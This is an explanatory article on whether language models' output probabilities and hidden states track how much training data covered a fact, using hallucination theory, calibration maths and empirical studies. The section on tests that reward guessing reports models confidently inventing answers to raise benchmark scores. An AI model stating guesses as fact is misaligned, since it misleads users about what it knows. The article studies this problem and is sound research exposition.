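# Can a language model's internal confidence tell densely trained from sparsely trained parts of its output?

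## What does it mean to ask whether a model can tell where its training data was thin?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, in which some people, places and events appear in millions of documents and others in a handful or none. The model will write about any of them on request, and the sentences read much the same. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of how much training data covered a topic in the numbers the model computes as it produces text.

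A language model should complete "Dante Alighieri died in the city of" with "Ravenna", a fact stated in a great many books and web pages. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave a model the same kind of prompt about a much less documented man, Alemayehu Shumye, and it continued with "Addis Ababa". This answer is correct and as fluent as the one about Dante. But when they searched the training data for the passages that most influenced it, the top result was a biography of a political scientist in California who is also named Alemayehu. They suggest that in such cases the model falls back on statistical links, such as those between names and nationalities, which a reader could not tell from the wording.

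### What a model computes when it writes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer that Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* cuts "Manifesto" into "Man", "if" and "esto". At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The output probability of a token is the probability the model assigned to it. For a whole answer it is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms instead. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens:

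$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the three tokens of "Manifesto" get probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.99. The word's probability is their product, about 0.36, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, because completing the word after "Man" is close to spelling. Averaging token probabilities over a long answer can hide uncertainty at the one token that determined a particular name or date.

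Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how widely probability is spread over the possible continuations at a step. It is zero when one continuation has all the probability, one bit when two share it equally, and two bits when four do. High entropy need not mean ignorance, since many words could reasonably follow "Dante was a". *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) separates this harmless variety from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with more data.

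The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from those numbers. To build one, researchers collect hidden states for, say, a few thousand names, label each name as well or poorly covered, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) describes an early related method that estimated how much the model knew about a subject from internal features alone, when the input was only "This document describes" and a name. A familiarity signal is internal activity that differs between well-covered and poorly covered subjects.

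How researchers can run such tests depends on whether the model is a base model, which has learned only to predict text, or a post-trained model, which has had further training to act as an assistant. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) used base models, so its quiz questions were rewritten as unfinished sentences, such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network", and the next words were checked. Researchers can also ask an assistant how sure it is, which is called its verbal confidence, or count its abstentions, the times it declines to answer. In either kind of model, a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact.

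### Measuring training support

Training support is the amount of training text relevant to what the model is writing. A stretch of output is dense if it has a lot of training support and sparse if it has little. Nobody can measure training support directly, so every study counts a proxy instead.

Statements of a fact are the obvious thing to count, but they are hard to search for because real text doesn't word a fact in one standard way. To imitate natural exposure to invented facts, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) generated 200 to 300 short documents per entity in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, some of which only implied the fact. Variety also affects how well a model learns a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated sentence often gave answers that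 were close but not exact, so their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications of the fact cut that gap to 3 or 4 points.

Even a perfect count of how often the training data stated a fact would not fully show whether a model can retrieve it, because retrieval can also depend on text that never mentions the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested 300 facts that models had met only as plain statements. When every other fact in training was also a plain statement, the models produced none of the 300 in list form. When a fifth of the target facts, none of them among the 300, also appeared as requests, exact recall of the 300 in list form rose to 74%.

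Counting how often names appear in training data is easier. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion training tokens of OLMo 3, a model family with public training data, and counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, including their aliases. They first had to remove aliases such as "us" for the United States, which also matches the pronoun. Missed mentions are harder to fix than false matches. The Buffalo Bills, an American football team, also appear as "Buffalo", "The Bills" and "the team", and a search for the full name finds none of these. Adding the short forms brings in pages about the city. Gottesman and colleagues found that as they retrieved more passages, the share that were about the right subject fell as low as 27% with string search, compared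 with more than 97% when they searched a corpus with every mention labelled. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end processors, and the OLMo corpus is about two thousand times larger.

A name count also ignores which facts came with the name. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) instead counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They checked one matched document by hand for each of 300 questions. A third held enough to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant, so about 40% of the matches were noise. Despite this noise, the pair count did better than a count of either name alone on questions whose two names shared fewer than five documents, where the single-name counts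 no longer correlated with the models' accuracy. When they deleted the matched documents for a sample of questions and retrained a model from scratch, accuracy dropped on the questions that had had many matches, which is good evidence that the count measures something real. However, they discarded every question with a pair count of zero as a probable labelling error, which limits what the study can show about thin data because the sparsest cases are missing.

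Counting word sequences requires no list of names. Zhang and colleagues looked up runs of one to five tokens in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, so they can handle a question about who said "I think, therefore I am". Such counts leave out reworded text, and the amount left out can be large. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, although an exact-match count would be zero for each one. It could do so because of near-copies, shorter overlapping fragments and predictable patterns such as counting. Stricter filters that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%. *Extractable Memorization From First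 Principles* (2026) proposes counting any sequence within a set distance of the original, which deals with light edits.

Removing duplicates by comparing strings would not deal with the same content in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected training items that matched programming test problems in substance and ran the usual duplicate filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the items. That figure applies to coding problems, not biographies, but a filter that compares strings would have the same weakness with reworded biographies.

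Most companies do not publish their training data, so there is nothing to count. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in, on the assumption that people look up what the web discusses. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with real counts using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.76 over all their names, but it averaged 0.10 among the 200 rarest names of each type and was 0.003 for the rarest people. The 0.76 probably overstates how well page views track real counts, because the sample held only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names of each type, and two groups that far apart are easy to put in order. Page views can therefore separate famous names from obscure ones, but they are close to useless for ranking the obscure ones.

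Other stand-ins for training support also disagree with each other. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 links in a graph of facts but appeared only once in a 100-million-token sample of Wikipedia. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) validates page views by their correlation with the probability that 22 models give to a name (0.70 on average, range 0.51 to 0.85). This correlation supports using page views to predict what models find familiar, but because it is calculated from output probability, it cannot be independent evidence of whether output probability follows training support.

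Finally, no counting method can account for how models generalise from related text, as the Addis Ababa answer suggests they do. Chang and colleagues gave their model one extra training step on a chosen passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average, while passages picked for their estimated influence, whether or not they state the fact, raised it by 0.90%. For a prompt about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, an influential passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam, which is decent evidence for "Dutch". In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and showed no trend with popularity, apparently because names reveal the answer. Influential passages more often stated the fact in larger models, so this problem seems to shrink with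 scale. Still, any claim that a model "never saw" something depends on how reliable the count is.

### Calibration, discrimination and an AUROC by hand

Suppose a model, or a probe on a model, gives each answer a confidence score. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the answers are right, so that answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values.

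The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a score puts a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. "Positive" can stand for any property, including dense training support. Here are six invented answers with a probe's score for each:

| Answer | Training support | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dense | 0.95 | yes |
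| B | dense | 0.80 | no |
| C | dense | 0.60 | yes |
| D | sparse | 0.85 | no |
| E | sparse | 0.50 | no |
| F | sparse | 0.30 | yes |

Three dense answers and three sparse ones make nine pairs. A scores above D, E and F, which is three wins. B loses to D and beats E and F, and C does the same, for two wins each. Seven wins out of nine give an AUROC of 0.78. (A tie would count as half a win.)

Halving every score leaves all nine comparisons unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.78. Calibration does change, because the average score falls from 0.67 to 0.33 while half the answers are still correct. Real methods can also do better on one measure and worse on the other. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored true and false statements with several measures. For English, perplexity, which is a function of the average log-probability above, reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared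 with 0.55 for the probability of the whole sequence. But sequence probability was better calibrated, with an average gap of 0.12 between confidence and the actual share of true statements, compared with 0.48 for perplexity. Some of that 0.48 may come from rescaling, since perplexity is not limited to values between 0 and 1 and they had to rescale it first.

### Four questions

"Can the model tell?" runs together four questions that need different evidence.

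1. Does any internal signal follow training support?
2. Does that signal predict whether the answer is correct?
3. Can an outside detector read it?
4. Does the model itself act on it or report it?

For the six invented answers, the answer to the first question is yes, because the score ranks dense above sparse fairly well. The answer to the second is no. When the positives are instead the correct answers, A, C and F, A scores above all three wrong answers, C above only E, and F above none, so the AUROC is 4/9, or 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. For example, B might name the city where a famous composer worked instead of the one where he was born, and F might be the nationality of an unknown person, guessed correctly from the surname.

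The answer to the third question depends on how much access the observer has to the model. The score in the table came from a probe, which needs the model's hidden states. Someone who uses the same model through a website sees only its text and may be unable to recover the signal from it.

As for the fourth, suppose the model writes all six answers in the same flat tone and, when asked, says it is 90% sure of each. The probe detects a difference that the model does not report. Conversely, an assistant might decline to answer E and F but give an unrelated reason. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that any later computation depends on it. To find that out, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

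This gives a testable meaning to the remark that a remembered detail and an invented one "feel identical" to the model. It means that no difference in internal state between the two cases affects what the model does or says. Hidden states for two different names always differ somehow, so the relevant difference would have to recur across many well-covered subjects and be missing for poorly covered ones. Altering it would also have to change the wording, the stated confidence or the rate of abstention. If altering the probe's signal changed nothing in any of the six answers, and no other difference between them had an effect, they would count as identical in this sense, despite the 0.78. The definition covers only computation and behaviour, and leaves open whether a model experiences anything.

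## Why are rarely seen facts invented so fluently?

To train a base model, a program goes through a collection of documents passage by passage, computes the model's probability for each next token, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. These adjustments reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a text $x$. The loss is computed the same way for every token, whether the token is a comma or part of a birth date.

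*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with made-up training sentences such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1". Training on this sentence raises the probability of a date after "birthday is" and of a slash between two numbers. Every other birthday sentence in this format does the same, so the model soon writes well-formed dates after any name. Training on the sentence also raises the probability of 4/1 after Mia Holdner's name, but sentences about other people don't help with that. If her birthday appears once in the training data, the model gets one adjustment towards her date and many thousands towards the format. For someone whose birthday never appears, the model gets only the adjustments towards the format.

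Probabilities that are useful for predicting text can produce false statements when used to write it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a person named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but using the same probabilities to write whole sentences mostly produces descriptions of lunches that never happened.

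### Estimating what the training data left out

Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a theorem. They assume that the training documents are independent samples from a fixed source, that each contains at most one fact, and that all the facts are true. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that those in the training data give no clue about which other claims are true.

The theorem depends on the missing mass, the chance that the next statement from the source contains a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can count unseen facts, but Alan Turing devised an estimate of this chance, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the training data made up of facts that appear exactly once. It works because, if one statement is removed at random from the training data, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The next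 statement from the source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so it should be new about as often. A fact with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected missing mass after $n$ samples and $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the expected share of facts seen once, which is nearly the same number.

Calibration has a special meaning in this theorem. It compares the probability with which a model produces a claim to how often such claims occur in the source's text. A calibrated model has to leave roughly the missing mass for claims it never saw. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is:

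$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by $n$. The third term is tiny for lunches, because there are so many combinations of person, food, place and day. For birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the term is 300/364, or about 0.82. The bound is then uninformative unless more than 82% of the training statements are facts that appear only once.

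### The singleton rate and a birthday example

The 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, has a version that does work for birthdays. A revised form appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It adds prompts, such as a question about one person's birthday, and allows "I don't know" as a valid reply. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The singleton rate, $sr$, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

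$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$ and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

Suppose the training data has 1,000 birthday statements, 800 about a hundred famous people and 200 about people mentioned only once. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source should be about people the model has never seen. Guessing gets one in 365 of those right, which leaves an overall error rate of about 19.9%. This would hold even if the model had memorised all 200 one-off birthdays, because the errors come from people who are not in the data. The one-off birthdays are used to estimate how many questions will be about such people.

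The correction for wrong answers is only 2/364, about half a percentage point, but the correction for sample size can be large. It is about 2.4 when $N$ is 1,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a collection that small. With 100 million statements and the same 20% singleton rate, the sample-size correction falls to 0.015 and the bound is 18% minus any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would err at most about 20.1% of the time in this larger case, so the bound could not be much higher.

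The result also assumes that people's questions cover the same topics, in the same proportions, as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when it fails. That seems right for questions about obscure people, but someone who asks only about celebrities should see far fewer errors.

### Why the same training gets spelling right

The proof compares writing text with a yes-or-no task, classifying whether a text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts from the source and half are errors picked at random. The model becomes a classifier if we count a text as valid whenever its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of possible errors. With $V$ for the set of valid texts, Kalai and colleagues show that

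$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{classify}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

If a person's birthday is not in the data and the model cannot abstain, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Half of the test items are the right date, so the classifier is wrong half the time. Doubling that rate and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 99.73% for the model. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

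Spelling is at the other extreme. One of the error examples in the 2025 paper is "Greatings. How kan eye help?" Correct spelling recurs throughout the training data, so a model can learn to give a misspelled sentence a very low probability. The classification error is close to zero, so the bound does not require any mistakes. This is why a base model can spell almost perfectly while making up birthdays.

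All of this depends on $\delta$ being small, where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the source gives them. If the two totals differ, multiplying the model's probabilities for those texts by a suitable factor, then rescaling all its probabilities to sum to one, would lower the cross-entropy loss. $\delta$ should therefore be near zero once training has reached a minimum, and OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4 before reinforcement learning is consistent with this.

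### An invented date has high entropy behind it

Suppose a model gives probability 0.99 to a well-known person's correct birthday and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over the remaining dates. The entropy is about 0.17 bits. For a person whose birthday never appeared in the training data, a calibrated model spreads its probability over about 365 dates, and the entropy is $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. If the model writes the date in the form "March 7", about 3.6 of those bits come from the month and 4.9 from the day.

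A model is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, if its confidence matches its accuracy. Such a model can give dates a probability of 0.99 only if those dates are right 99% of the time, and a guess about an unknown person's birthday is right once in 365. So the theory predicts that a well-calibrated model will make up birthdays and also that its output probabilities will show which ones it made up. Kalai and Vempala discuss earlier work that detected hallucinations from a model's internal state or token probabilities. They see no conflict between that work and their theorem, because even an ideal predictor would hallucinate.

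However, the prediction about entropy needs more than the small $\delta$ in the later theorem. A model could be certain of one random date for each of the 20% of people it never saw, and only 75% sure of the right date for everyone else. The total probability it gives to dates above the threshold is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.8$, and the source's total for the same dates is also about 0.8. So $\delta$ is almost zero, even though this model has *lower* entropy for the people it knows nothing about. Ruling out such a model requires calibration at each level of confidence, and we would have to measure whether real models have that.

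The text of an answer does not show the entropy of the distribution it was sampled from. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July in the day-first format the prompt requested, but possibly meant as 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Each answer looks like a remembered date on its own, and a reader can see the uncertainty only by comparing them. The model could state its probability, but Kalai and colleagues note that this would sound odd: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

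Once the model has written a date, everything that follows is conditioned on it. If a biography goes on to give the person's star sign, "Pisces" should get a probability near 1 after "March 7", whether the date was remembered or made up. When the date is made up, entropy is therefore high at the month and the day and then drops again, and later details are consistent with the invented date. Kalai and Vempala note that the model is also unlikely to continue with something like "actually never mind, I have no idea", because training documents rarely contain such retractions.

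### Where the theorem stops applying

Many facts follow patterns that a model can learn. It can learn the rule behind "572 < 120523" and apply it to numbers it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala also mention people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model could correctly predict their next lunch without having read about it. Similarly, it can guess a nationality from a surname. In these cases, a model can answer correctly and with low entropy despite sparse training data. Country capitals are fairly arbitrary, but they appear so often that the singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

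Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Most publications appear in several places, such as CVs, publisher pages and indexes, so few should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the parameters have to store much besides titles. If so, the singleton bound does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, and it gives no reason to expect high entropy in invented references.

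Some errors aren't caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

The theorem also assumes error-free training data. A falsehood that many documents repeat is as easy to learn as a fact, and the model can then state it with low entropy.

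An uncalibrated model can make fewer errors than the bound requires. One that always answers "I don't know" makes none, and neither does a program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise abstains. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. But an uncalibrated model can also do worse, for example by being certain of a wrong date for every unknown person. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, argues that post-training destroys calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. So the theorem guarantees neither a minimum rate of invention nor a difference in entropy for a post-trained model.

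Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on how these quantities are related. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem would lead one to expect an increase. This one was only half as steep as the singleton term alone would suggest, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

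They then made models less calibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a language model from 2019, on synthetic biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Miscalibration rose, and hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition cut them by 8 to 10%. Giving up calibration can reduce invention, but these results suggest that the method matters a lot. The models were small and old, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

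### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still make things up because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On 1,000 birthdays that a model has no information about, guessing earns about 2.7 points on average and produces about 997 false statements, while abstaining earns zero. Web search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

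Nine of the ten influential tests reviewed in the 2025 paper gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Ranking models by accuracy can also favor guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

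"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the scoring rule in the prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining scores 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds $t$. With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also added a check in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This check uses the difference in entropy but needs only the model's text, since two random guesses among 365 dates agree only once in 365 times on average, while two answers about a known date nearly always agree.

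When the prompt didn't state the scoring, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With one point deducted per error, the same check raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check helped at every penalty tested. With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering, even though the prompt stated the penalty.

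These results show that accuracy scores can discourage a method that reduces hallucination. They do not show how much such scores have shaped the models people use, because the study did not compare models trained under each scoring rule. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and adds that language models used as graders often prefer longer answers and mark fluent falsehoods as correct, which would further reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so tests that leave the scoring unstated are closer to ordinary use than the tests they propose.

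## Do a model's output probabilities follow how often it saw something?

A base model that is calibrated at every level of confidence should spread its probability over many dates for a birthday it never saw, and concentrate it on one date for a well-known birthday. To check this in a real model, researchers need both the model's probability for a text and an independent measure of how common that text is or how much training text supported it. To get the independent measure, they have built artificial sources of text, counted word sequences, written false histories and planted invented facts in the training data.

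### Text from a source with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by using one language model as the source of all the text. They trained a model of GPT-2's design on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated what it generated as a language of its own, in which every sentence has a probability they could compute exactly. Then they trained new models on a million of these generated sentences and tested them on 500,000 fresh ones. For each sentence $x$, they compared the new model's probability $p_M$ with the true probability $p_L$:

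$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

An error of zero is perfect, and an error of −2.3 means that the model gives the sentence a tenth of its true probability.

The model usually underestimated a sentence's probability, and its errors were larger for rarer sentences. On the training sentences, the error disappeared around the fifth pass through the data, for both common and rare sentences. It still underestimated sentences it hadn't trained on, especially the rarest ones. Training on 30 million sentences instead of one million reduced the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

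To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The models overestimated the probability of the heavily edited versions. So if the source gives the same tiny probability to an unusual but well-formed sentence and to a scrambled one, the trained model tends to give the scrambled one a higher probability. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that language models spread probability too evenly over possible texts.

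These results suggest that output probability falls as text gets rarer, and falls further than it should, but that low probability is a poor way to tell rare text from text that doesn't belong to the language. The models were small by current standards, and they learned from text generated by another neural network, which may have less structure than English. The study also measured sentences rather than facts, and a sentence that has never been written before can still state a fact that everyone knows.

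### Counts of word sequences

Zhang and colleagues used actual counts of word sequences from the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama-INCITE models. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require facts from memory, and from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. An answer counted as a hallucination unless it exactly matched an accepted one. The average count of the word sequences in a question predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two memory tasks, but did not predict it on CoQA. The log-probability of the answer was the best single predictor on all three.

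Answers that were very common in the training data were often wrong, perhaps because a model can easily produce a stock phrase whatever the question. A higher count went with being correct only among less frequent answers. A string can be common in the training data even if nothing there supports it as the answer to the question asked.

Zhang and colleagues then trained small classifiers to detect hallucinations, with and without the counts. On TriviaQA, a simple decision tree was right 77.3% of the time with log-probability alone and 78.1% with the counts added, a difference well within the variation between runs. On NQ-Open, the same kind of tree improved from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a plain cutoff on log-probability already reached 64.2%, and results varied a lot between runs. Some of the improvement came from a branch that isolated 57 wrong answers, including cases where the model had written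 "Q:" instead of an answer. The classifiers given the counts were also given the log-probability of the question, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the counts.

This is indirect evidence about output probability, because the study compared counts with errors rather than probabilities. One possible reason counts add almost nothing to log-probability on TriviaQA is that log-probability already reflects them. Another is that exact counts are only weakly related to knowledge, as the AUROC of 0.6 suggests. About 21% of the four-token sequences in NQ-Open questions, and 44% of the five-token ones, never appear in the 1.3 trillion tokens. One missing sequence, "asked king to send him", expresses an ordinary idea.

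### True and invented history

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, compared how a model handled true and false statements when they controlled all of its training data. They trained the base model, which has 318 million parameters, from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of classical Chinese, the literary language in use until the early 20th century.

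Their measure was perplexity, which turns the average log-probability of a text into a positive number:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Text to which the model assigns high probability has low perplexity.

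Chen and colleagues wrote 92 prompts each about real, fabricated and semi-fabricated events. One real event was the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi, and one fabricated event was an emperor ordering a campaign against the Arab Empire. Semi-fabricated prompts added a fictional act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for fabricated ones and 133 for semi-fabricated ones. The 2.39-fold difference between real and fabricated events is far too large to be chance.

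They also searched the training data and found the complete real prompts at most once, so the model had not simply memorised them. But the phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi appeared 40 times, while the phrase for a campaign against the Arabs never appeared. This supports the idea that probability follows frequency in the training data, at least for combinations of names and actions. It is weaker evidence that the model represents these events as true or false, because familiar phrases alone would lower the perplexity. The high perplexity for semi-fabricated events may partly reflect how strange it is for a record of examinations to mention flying.

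The perplexities are for prompts that people wrote. When a model makes up a claim itself, it usually generates continuations to which it assigns a high probability, so its own false claims should stand out less than the fabricated prompts did.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the gap during training. The ratio of fabricated to real perplexity rose from 1.21 to 1.50 between steps 2,500 and 13,000, but they measured it on only three prompts of each kind, and with so few the final difference was not statistically significant. The 92-prompt comparison is good evidence that the trained model has a gap, but there is only weak evidence that the gap grew steadily.

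The model's expressions of doubt did not increase over the same checkpoints. Chen and colleagues generated 30 to 50 continuations per prompt and counted classical phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". For unfamiliar questions, the rate varied between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend. It averaged 3.5%, compared with 8.3% for familiar questions. The rate is probably higher for familiar questions because officials in classical texts often open a confident answer with a formula such as "This foolish minister does not know", which the model reproduces when the format is familiar. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions is only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

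Chen and colleagues repeated both tests on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones. In the English models, the perplexity ratio rose with size, from 1.70 at 124 million parameters to 2.51 at 1.56 billion. The largest Japanese model separated real events from fabricated ones, but the two smaller ones did not. None of the eight models expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. The largest GPT-2 completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with 6.6 billion people.

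Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training before they will say "I don't know". Their results fit that conclusion for small base models. But the largest model they tested is very small by current standards, and counting fixed phrases would miss doubt expressed in other ways.

### The same family fact in two directions

Ni, Bi and colleagues had earlier compared common and uncommon questions about the same facts in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024). For 1,513 pairs of a celebrity and a parent, they asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 either to name the celebrity's mother or father, or to name a child of the parent. They assumed, without counting, that texts about celebrities mention their parents more often than texts about the parents mention the celebrity.

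Ni and colleagues labelled an answer "uncertain" if its average log-probability fell below a cutoff, and "certain" otherwise. They then measured agreement, the share of answers that were either correct and labelled "certain" or wrong and labelled "uncertain". The last column below, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows what the agreement would be if every answer got the same label.

| Model | Question | Correct | Labelled uncertain | Agreement | Agreement with one label for all |
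|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | parent | 57.8% | 38.8% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | child | 13.2% | 93.4% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | parent | 54.8% | 21.1% | 68.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | child | 15.4% | 86.1% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Agreement was higher for the child questions, but most answers to them were wrong, so labelling every answer uncertain does almost as well as using the probabilities. On the parent questions, using the probabilities beat giving every answer the same label by 14 to 19 points. Ni and colleagues take the higher agreement to mean that the models are better at recognising what they don't know when questions are less common, but the differences in the last column suggest otherwise.

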